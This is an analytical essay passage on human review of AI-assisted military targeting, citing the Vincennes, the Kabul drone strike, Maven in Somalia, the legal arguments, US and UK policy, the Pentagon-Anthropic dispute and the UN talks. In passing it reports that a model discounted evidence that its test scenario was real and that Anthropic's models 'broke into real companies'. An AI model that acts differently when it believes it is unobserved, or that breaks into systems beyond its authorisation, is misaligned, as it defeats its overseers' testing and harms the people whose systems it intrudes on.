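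*AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the speed of approval came up at a hearing in Washington on 16 September 2026, where witnesses told members of Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions. The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's notice for a congressional hearing that day, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, lists witnesses from organizations including Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and the Carnegie Endowment. The commission wanted to examine risks including the loss of meaningful human control over life-and-death decisions.

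Just Security warns that if operators lose the expertise and confidence to question AI, their oversight may become "a procedural formality". It cites the reports about Lavender. One Lavender user described spending 20 seconds on each target. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports that operators had only seconds were probably wrong, and that Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept. Oversight could be a formality even when operators have plenty of time, because they may still only confirm that a score is above the commander's threshold.

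### The USS Vincennes

People have also made fatal mistakes when the machine's data were right. On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the US military's inquiry, compared what the crew remembered with what the ship's Aegis combat system recorded.

The airliner had taken off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. About seven minutes later the Vincennes fired two missiles at it. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and its crew had been told to expect possible attacks by aircraft. (Iran had F-14 fighters at Bandar Abbas.)

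Aegis recorded the plane climbing and transmitting a civilian identification code. But men in the ship's control room reported an F-14 descending towards them. One operator had reported a military code, which probably came from another aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas. A sailor checked the airline timetable but didn't find the flight, which had left 27 minutes late. An officer suggested that the plane might be a commercial one, and the captain acknowledged this, but the reports of a descending fighter continued.

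Fogarty concluded that stress, fixation on the task and an unconscious distortion of data may have played a major part. Once the crew had accepted that an F-14 was attacking, they fitted new information to that belief. This is confirmation bias, the tendency to seek evidence for an existing belief and discount evidence against it. When several men repeated that the plane was descending, that would also have seemed like confirmation, although they were listening to one another on the ship's voice circuits.

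Kahn and colleagues treat the case as an example of algorithm aversion, writing that Aegis correctly identified an airliner and the crew rejected the identification. Fogarty's findings fit that description only loosely. Aegis measured the plane's height and received its code, but people had to work out what the plane was. Aegis's large displays didn't show whether a plane was climbing or descending, so an operator had to compare successive numbers on a small screen while others shouted reports. The crew misread correct data, which is different from deciding to overrule a machine.

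A few lines of software could have compared those numbers and displayed the word "climbing", and Fogarty recommended that the Navy look into showing this on the large screens. Here it would have been better to leave more of the interpreting to the machine.

### The Kabul drone strike

The crew of the Vincennes had minutes to decide, but the Americans who killed an aid worker's family in Kabul on 29 August 2021 had watched his car for about eight hours. Three days earlier, a suicide bomber had killed 13 American service members and many Afghans at the city's airport, and intelligence warned of another attack involving a white Toyota Corolla. Drone operators followed the aid worker, Zemari Ahmadi, in a car of that kind as he made stops around the city and men loaded containers into it. Analysts thought the containers held explosives, but they probably held water.

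The strike killed ten civilians, seven of them children. According to Airwars, the Pentagon at first defended it and later called it a "tragic mistake". Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, investigated the strike and reported in November 2021 that he had found no violation of the law. He blamed errors in execution combined with confirmation bias and poor communication. The video showed a child near the car about two minutes before the launch, but he said a viewer who wasn't looking for a child could easily miss it.

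More time doesn't correct confirmation bias if people spend it collecting ambiguous evidence. Suppose a white Corolla has a 1 per cent chance of carrying a bomb, and analysts see five suspicious acts, such as a man loading a container. If each act is only 1.2 times as likely for a bomber as for anyone else, all five together raise the chance to about 2.5 per cent. If analysts who already suspect the driver treat each act as three times as likely for a bomber, they will arrive at 71 per cent. (These figures are invented, and they assume the acts are independent.)

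One of Said's recommendations was that someone in the strike cell be assigned to challenge the team's conclusions. MAI-DxO's simulated panel of doctors included a similar role, and a person or a program could fill it in a strike cell. In Kabul, a challenger might have asked how many other white Corollas were on the road and what an innocent driver would be carrying.

Larry Lewis argues that checking matters more than whether a person or a machine decides, and his argument fits both cases. In each, people started from the belief that the plane or car was hostile and didn't test it seriously enough before the launch. A program that started from the same belief could have made the same mistake, and so could a second officer who heard only the first officer's conclusion.

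### Somalia before and after Maven

If human reviewers reliably corrected Maven's errors, using Maven in a campaign should not make strikes more harmful to civilians. Shabibi looked for evidence in Somalia, where Airwars has tracked alleged American strikes since 2007 and where Maven arrived in December 2017.

Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026) reports that Airwars recorded 64 alleged American strikes and at least 25 civilian deaths in the two years before Maven arrived. In the two years after, Airwars recorded 153 strikes and at least 79 civilian deaths. The share of strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians rose from about one in seven to more than one in five.

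Most of the increase in deaths came from the larger number of strikes. Deaths per strike rose by about a third, from 0.39 to 0.52. At the earlier rate, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people. The extra strikes therefore account for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher rate accounts for the other 19. The rise from one strike in seven to one in five is less certain, because chance alone could produce a difference of that size with so few strikes.

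The rules for strikes had changed shortly before Maven arrived. In March 2017 President Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities". According to The Intercept (2020), this removed a requirement to be nearly certain that a strike would not injure or kill non-combatants. Donald Bolduc, the general who then led American special operations forces in Africa, told The Intercept (2019) that the burden of proof for choosing targets "changed dramatically". The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military used private contractors more.

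Looser rules alone could have increased both the number of strikes and the harm from each one. Maven could also have contributed by finding more people to attack, or it may even have prevented some deaths that the looser rules would otherwise have caused. The comparison can't separate these explanations, and the looser rules were already in force for about nine months of the "before" period.

A better test would compare strikes that used Maven with similar strikes that didn't, under the same rules and in the same months. But the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, so Shabibi considers it nearly impossible to establish AI's role in enough cases to draw significant conclusions. The figures don't support the claim that Maven made strikes safer for civilians, though they also don't establish that it made them more dangerous. Palantir, which joined the project later, told Airwars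 and The Intercept that Maven's technology is critical to protecting civilians in war.

### What makes a review effective

A reviewer needs to see the evidence behind a recommendation, with its date and origin. Officials discovered the mistake about the Chinese ship when they examined the evidence behind a properly formatted report. If the screen shows only "launcher, 0.87", the reviewer can accept or reject the number but can't check it. Adding an explanation may not help much. Research that Kahn and colleagues cite found that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, and that the best designs make people think critically about the output and verify it independently.

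The order in which the reviewer sees the picture and the software's label also matters. An analyst could record an answer before seeing the label, as participants did at West Point. This takes longer, so a commander might reserve it for targets near homes or for a random sample of the list. Where the two answers differ, someone has to find out why, because always preferring the analyst's answer would throw away the software's correct detections.

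Reviewers also need a source that doesn't share the software's mistake. Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) reports that in July 2026 three members of the House of Representatives introduced a bill that would, for five years, require commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source, except in missile defence. The requirement would be useful, but a non-AI source isn't always independent. The outdated database entry for the Minab school came from people, and a commander who checked Maven's recommendation against it would have found that they matched.

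If a sound review takes 30 minutes, the staff of 20, with 120 hours available between them each day, can review 240 targets a day. Reviewing all 1,000 would take 500 hours, or about 83 people working six hours each. A commander who can't add staff and won't shorten the list is in practice choosing a weaker review, and should know roughly how many more errors will get through.

A reviewer who finds a problem can't prevent a strike without the authority to hold it. If targeting software takes one click to approve a target and a written case to object, as approvals do in many offices, tired reviewers will tend to approve doubtful targets. The block on release suggested for the map check would be safer if any reviewer could trigger it by stating a doubt, and only a different person could lift it. Commanders would also have to avoid judging reviewers by the number of targets they clear.

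Finally, reviewers can't improve unless they learn which of their decisions were wrong, and American records provide little of this feedback. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* estimates that American actions there have killed between 91 and 167 civilians, while US forces have confirmed five deaths. Airwars relies partly on local reports, which can be mistaken, but a reviewer trained on the official count would conclude that errors are rare. *2025 Civilian Casualties Report Reveals U.S. Civilian Protection Gaps* (Zahn, 2026) finds that the military has not accounted for dozens of victims from 2025. Army Times' *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's inspector general found the department had begun shutting down its programme for reducing civilian harm, despite a legal duty to maintain it.

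Armed forces can get some feedback on their reviewers without waiting for investigators to reach a bombed site. They can plant known errors among the real proposals, blocked so that no one can strike them, much as airport security services insert images of fictional weapons into X-ray scans. If reviewers catch 35 of 50 planted errors, their true detection rate for errors of that kind is probably between 56 and 81 per cent. Repeating the test with seven minutes per target and then with 30 would show how much the extra time helps, and a commander could use the results to decide how many targets the staff can review in a day.

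## Why law and policy keep the decision with people

Even if an armed force ran the planted-error test and found that its software alone chose targets as accurately as the software and reviewers together, many lawyers and officers would still want a person to decide. They give four reasons: machines are not reliable enough, people notice morally relevant facts that machines miss, somebody must be answerable for an attack, and it is wrong in itself for a machine to decide to kill. The same person often holds several of these views, which makes it hard to see what would change their mind. It helps to ask which reasons would still apply if a machine judged better than trained officers.

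### Soldiers' mistakes and machines' mistakes

If a machine made fewer mistakes than officers, the objection about reliability would no longer apply. People disagree about whether anyone can build such a machine and how its owners would know they had. The ICRC wants states to rule out autonomous weapons that target people. It argues that protecting civilians, and fighters who are out of the fight, requires people to make "difficult and highly contextual" legal assessments. Trabucco and Heller reply in *Beyond the Ban* that this assumes machines will never be able to make such assessments and that soldiers reliably can. They consider both empirical questions, and found no systematic comparison of machines and soldiers.

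In one reported case from Afghanistan, American soldiers saw a group of people in an area where the enemy had attacked before. The soldiers took them for men because they wore no headscarves, and took the metal objects in their hands for guns. The people were women and girls who were cutting grass with sickles and carrying it in their headscarves. The soldiers killed one and injured four, all aged between six and 17.

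Trabucco and Heller break this decision into tasks: recognising ordinary clothing, checking for the insignia of an armed group, telling grass-cutting from digging a fighting position, and telling a sickle from a rifle. They propose measuring soldiers and machines on each task and estimating how far each could improve. They expect machines to have some advantages. Heat, noise and lack of sleep don't affect a program. It also isn't holding a gun, and experiments have found that people who are holding one are more likely to see guns in other people's hands.

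However, a program trained on patrol reports like this one might learn to classify people without headscarves as men. Trabucco and Heller's evidence about machines is also thin. They cite a security system that identifies weapons with nearly 95 per cent accuracy, but it views people from a fixed distance and angle as they walk through a doorway, whereas distance and angle vary in a field.

Their evidence about soldiers is stronger. In the 1991 Gulf War, friendly fire destroyed 27 of the 35 American tanks and Bradley fighting vehicles lost. That share is high partly because the Iraqis destroyed only eight, and it isn't an error rate because it doesn't count the vehicles American gunners identified correctly.

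The roboticist Ronald Arkin is more optimistic. Trabucco and Heller summarise six reasons he gave in 2013. A robot has no instinct for self-preservation, so it can wait for more information when a frightened soldier would shoot. Its sensors will eventually be better than human eyes, it feels no hatred or exhaustion, and it can combine information from more sources faster than a person can. It does not discard information that contradicts expectations, a habit called "scenario fulfilment". A robot working beside soldiers could also report their war crimes. Arkin concludes that using such machines could become "a moral requirement".

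Some of these advantages apply only in comparison with infantry. The drone crew in Kabul was in no danger and had plenty of time, but still attacked an aid worker. The claim about scenario fulfilment is now harder to defend, since Claude Mythos 5 discounted the evidence that its "simulation" was real.

Suppose, though, that a machine made fewer mistakes overall, wrongly attacking 20 targets in 1,000 where officers would wrongly attack 50. Trabucco and Heller argue that banning the machine would mean preferring more deaths to fewer "simply because humans are doing the killing". They add that the duty to take precautions covers the choice of weapon, so a state that owned such machines would be legally required to use them.

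Whether the machine should replace the officers also depends on how well they would perform together. If the officers caught half of the machine's errors, only ten wrongful attacks would remain. The machine could also lead to more wrongful attacks by making attacks easier to carry out. If the force carried out 3,000 attacks instead of 1,000, a 2 per cent error rate would produce 60 wrongful attacks, more than the officers' original 50.

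The objection to autonomous weapons that Heller finds most persuasive is that they would reduce casualties and so make it easier for democratic states to go to war. He notes that most weapons developed over the past century have had the same effect.

Trabucco and Heller suggest that where machines can't yet reliably distinguish lawful targets, armed forces could let them attack only things that are "without question, targetable", such as tanks. This would remove the harder problem of working out who is a fighter. But a detector could still mistake a tractor for a tank, so Trabucco and Heller go too far in believing that the restriction would essentially guarantee compliance with the principle of distinction.

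### What a person may notice

A soldier bathing in a river remains a lawful target. A program that followed the law perfectly could put him on its list, while an enemy rifleman with the same view might decide not to shoot. Philosophers call this the "naked soldier" case. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, use it to argue that correctly identifying someone as a lawful target doesn't settle whether to attack him, though they don't argue that killing the soldier would be wrong. They reason that a person can notice something important without looking for it and hold fire, but designers can't train a targeting system on every fact that might matter.

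Wood and Rebera draw on virtue ethics, the tradition from Aristotle that puts character before rules. They argue that an experienced officer of good character sees what a situation calls for, much as a good animal handler can tell from small signs what an animal is about to do. They call this practical judgement and hold that nobody can write it down as a set of instructions. If people could, they add, designers would probably have put it into the software already.

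That last step has the same weakness as Suchman's argument, because neural networks don't need written instructions. An image model might be able to report that the man is bathing, and an army could program its weapons to hold fire in such cases. But someone would first have to decide that bathing matters, although the law doesn't treat it as relevant.

A better machine would therefore weaken this reason but not remove it. Even if it noticed everything an officer would, people would still have to decide when to spare someone the law allows them to kill. Heller answers that complying with the law doesn't require compassion, that compassion can also lead to bad results in combat, and that anger and stress do far more harm than compassion does good. His first point is right, but the naked soldier case is about restraint beyond what the law requires. His point about anger and stress is harder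 to answer, because an army that relies on its soldiers' feelings can't choose which feelings they have.

The argument also depends on what the decision-maker can see, because an officer who approves a name after hearing a voice recording won't know that the man is bathing.

Wood and Rebera accept that commanders can sometimes use opaque systems, whose route from input to output nobody can fully trace. They treat judgement as a limited resource that fatigue and overload use up. In their example, a commander can handle the present threat but expects to be overwhelmed if the enemy opens another front. She should look first to subordinates and to simpler, predictable software. If those are not enough, she may give an opaque system work such as sorting surveillance data or intercepting incoming missiles, to keep her attention for decisions that need it.

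Wood and Rebera's default is not to use an opaque system. They think a commander who understands one poorly should limit its area and hours of operation more tightly or leave it switched off. But this plan depends on commanders recognising when their own judgement is failing, and tired people are often bad at that. Wood and Rebera want institutional rules as a check on snap decisions, and would have superiors withhold the systems from commanders who lack the necessary self-knowledge.

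### Who answers for a strike

The 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to verify the target. The ICRC interprets this as a duty on people, and concludes that human beings must make all the legal determinations, including whether a person is a lawful target, not only whether an attack is proportionate.

The ICRC also sets conditions that nominal human approval would not meet. Users must be able to understand the software's output, challenge it and check it against another source, and they need time to deliberate. Relying on a single system's output to decide that something is a military objective is unlikely to satisfy the law. The ICRC is particularly concerned about software that merges several steps of analysis into one recommendation, because the user may then be able to decide only whether to trust the system.

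This reason would still hold if a machine were right more often than any officer, because a court could not punish the machine and a victim's family could not claim compensation from it. Wood and Rebera similarly argue that a machine can take over the functions of a military role, but the responsibility has to pass to some person.

A commander can be answerable for an attack, however, without approving each target. A commander who releases an autonomous weapon over a valley for two hours has planned and decided upon an attack, and can answer for choosing that weapon, place and time. The protocol's wording fits that commander and an officer who approves one launcher as a target equally well. People who accept human accountability can still disagree about the ICRC's further claim that legal assessments must concern a specific attack.

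Critics worry about a gap in accountability. Suppose careful tests found that a weapon was wrong 2 per cent of the time, and a commander relied on those tests and released it in suitable conditions. If it then destroyed a farmer's lorry, nobody may have had the intent, knowledge or recklessness that a war crime requires. Heller thinks such gaps are significantly overstated and sees no significant difference between autonomous weapons and soldiers in this respect. The Kabul strike partly supports him, since people made every decision and the inspector general still found no violation of the law.

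If an officer made the decision, investigators can ask what the officer believed and why. They can't rerun the officer's decision with different evidence, but they may be able to rerun a program's, as Anthropic did after its models broke into real companies. They can do this only if the armed force has kept the inputs and the exact version of the program, and lets investigators use them.

Heller would replace the popular demand for "meaningful human control" with "meaningful human certification", in which people focus on testing and approving a weapon before anyone uses it. This would put responsibility on identifiable people who have time to think. The ICRC objects that machine learning can fail in ways testers can't anticipate, and that enemies deliberately change their behaviour. Tests in dry, open country, for example, would be poor evidence of how a weapon would perform in snow.

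### Whether killing by machine is wrong in itself

Christof Heyns, a former UN investigator of unlawful killings, believed that a machine "cannot do justice to the gravity of the decision" to use force, even if it is more accurate than people, and that a human being should decide afresh each time. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argues that autonomous weapons fail to respect the humanity of our enemies, as we are obliged to do. Heller quotes both to respond to them.

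Improving the machine can't answer this objection, because the objection doesn't depend on results. Heller instead argues that the machine doesn't decide anything. In his view, it carries out targeting rules that people gave it, so when it kills, the people who chose the rules and activated it have decided to kill. He points out that Sparrow himself accepts that a robot can be seen as a tool one person uses to try to kill another.

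This is a good answer to the idea of a robot with a will of its own, but it doesn't meet Heyns's demand. If an officer orders a weapon to fire at anything that matches a stored image with 95 per cent confidence, the officer has made one decision about a whole class of targets, and nobody has made a new decision about the person in front of the weapon.

The ICRC makes a similar argument about intent. It says the user of an autonomous weapon intends to hit any vehicle that fits a technical signature, somewhere within an area and at some time in the next few minutes or hours, whereas the user of an ordinary weapon intends to hit a particular armoured vehicle at a specific corner now. Heller replies that armed forces have long attacked in this general way without ethical objection. A helicopter crew can release the Mark 46 torpedo, in service since the early 1960s, to search for any submarine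 within range. Soldiers also fire into places where they only suspect the enemy is hiding, to make him reveal himself.

His examples show that an attacker doesn't always need a specific target in mind. But a torpedo of this kind is acceptable largely because almost anything it finds will be a warship, whereas a weapon searching for launchers near a town will also find cranes, fuel tankers and buses. Firing at a suspected position is lawful only if the suspicion is reasonable and the fire won't harm civilians excessively.

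Some critics make weaker versions of the objection, arguing that a killer must bear the psychological burden of killing or must risk his own life. Heller answers that few soldiers in a firefight reflect on the value of life, and that drone operators suffer far less post-traumatic stress than soldiers in close combat. A rule that killers must risk their lives would also prohibit cruise missiles, high-altitude bombing and snipers.

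Anyone who holds that machine killing is wrong in itself has to accept more wrongful attacks when the machine is more accurate than a person. In the earlier example, keeping the machine out of use would mean 30 more in every 1,000. A defender of this view might answer that many people would want a human judge to pass a death sentence even if a program convicted fewer innocent people. But the civilians whom the machine would have spared also have a moral claim, and it isn't obvious that showing more respect to the people who are targeted justifies those civilians' deaths.

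Some attacks that a person approved would also fail Heyns's standard. An officer who spends 20 seconds on each name technically makes a fresh decision each time, but hardly gives it the thought that a decision to kill requires.

### What American and British policy requires

Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, sets American policy on autonomous weapons. Heller quotes the January 2023 version, which counts a weapon as autonomous even if an operator can override it. That version requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require a person to approve every strike. In a 2018 paper for UN talks, the American government explained that "appropriate" was a flexible term and that no fixed level suits every situation.

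Under the 2023 text, a commander can therefore exercise judgement before releasing an autonomous weapon. Suppose the weapon is sent to look for launchers in an area where 20 lorries are also driving. If it mistakes 1 per cent of lorries for launchers, there is an 18 per cent chance that it will misidentify at least one. The commander can decide that this risk is too high and choose an emptier area or a shorter search. That is a real exercise of judgement, but it depends on the 1 per cent figure being right for that area.

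The directive also requires senior officials to review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use. It exempts some types, including supervised weapons that defend bases and ships from sudden missile attacks. The deputy defense secretary can waive the review if the military need is urgent.

Admiral Cooper's promise about final decisions therefore goes further than the 2023 directive. A commander can adopt that practice, and a successor can drop it. The directive is departmental policy, so the Pentagon can change it without a vote in Congress.

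British policy leaves similar room. In 2022 the Ministry of Defence called for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. People could supervise the weapon as it operates or set limits beforehand. The ministry also said that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop them. The two statements are compatible only because the ministry did not count a weapon as fully autonomous if people had set suitable limits on it.

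American definitions are also in dispute. In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) argued in July for updating them, at a time when there was no agreement on what "autonomous weapons" meant. Meanwhile, President Trump directed the armed forces and national security agencies in June to adopt AI faster, as Weaver (2026) reports in *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*. The Pentagon is also creating an Autonomous Warfare Command, which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed this autumn, according to Vincent (2026) in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

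### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A dispute this year between the Pentagon and Anthropic, whose model Claude was part of Maven, centred on the difference between lawful and reliable use. Anthropic's contracts prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on the later court opinion. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept a similar term.

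Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, refused on 26 February. He wrote that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", but that today's frontier AI systems are not reliable enough to power them. He added that, without proper oversight, such weapons could not be relied on to exercise the critical judgement that professional troops show every day, and that the necessary guardrails didn't exist. Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on research to make the systems more reliable, but he said the department had not accepted.

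Amodei relied mainly on the argument about reliability and did not claim that killing by machine is wrong in itself, so his objection would weaken as the machines improved. He had no objection to Claude's existing work in intelligence analysis and operational planning, so the refusal did not cover cases where a person approves a target that Claude helped to identify.

The Pentagon wanted to use the models "for any lawful purpose" (Fortune, 2026). Emil Michael, the under secretary who handled the matter in public, called Amodei "a liar" with a "God complex" and accused him of wanting "to personally control the U.S military". Apart from the insults, there is a serious argument that elected governments and the law, not suppliers, should set the limits on weapons. Amodei agreed that the department makes military decisions and may choose its contractors. He claimed only the right not to supply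 a product for a use he considered unsafe.

Fortune also reports that Anthropic complained the Pentagon's new contract language had made "virtually no progress" on preventing the two uses. A promise to use Claude only lawfully would not have ruled out fully autonomous weapons, because the 2023 directive doesn't forbid them. The law would still have required the Pentagon to use them with distinction, proportionality and precautions, but its own officials would have judged whether Claude was reliable enough.

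The deadline passed on 27 February, and the war with Iran began the next day. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems posed a significant supply chain risk. Three days later the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. The Pentagon had earlier threatened both to label the company a security risk and to use emergency powers to compel its cooperation. Amodei had called these threats contradictory, because the second implied that Claude was essential.

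Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had used two legal powers. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that a federal judge in San Francisco found one of the designations unlawful in August. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority held that the department had "ample support" for concluding that continued use of Claude posed a national security risk covered by a 2018 procurement law. The ruling supports the department's right to exclude a supplier, but it doesn't establish that Claude could safely choose targets.

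On 13 October, Anthropic asked for a rehearing. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted on 20 November that the full court would probably grant one, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018.

### The UN decision to draft rules

A treaty could settle some of what suppliers and defence ministries now dispute, though not soon. On 21 November 2026, after five days of talks in Geneva, the 128 countries in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed to start work on an international instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. They have two years to do it, according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). Some governments objected to the word "negotiate", so the text commits the countries to "elaborate" an instrument, which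 doesn't have to be legally binding.

Most countries wanted binding rules before the meeting, but states that have the technology, including the United States and Russia, were reluctant. The convention works by consensus, so any one of them can block a text. The conference president, Julien Thoni, expects the work to establish which weapons humanitarian law forbids and which it allows under regulation. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down", and Human Rights Watch called the outcome disappointing.

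Which rules governments choose will depend on which of the four reasons they accept. A ban on weapons that can't reliably tell soldiers from civilians would cover fewer weapons as the technology improved. The ICRC and Stop Killer Robots want a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, and Stop Killer Robots would include weapons under human control. That ban would still apply to a machine that judged better than any officer. A duty to name a person responsible for every weapon release would also still apply as machines improved, and the reluctant states might accept it more readily because they already maintain that their commanders are responsible.
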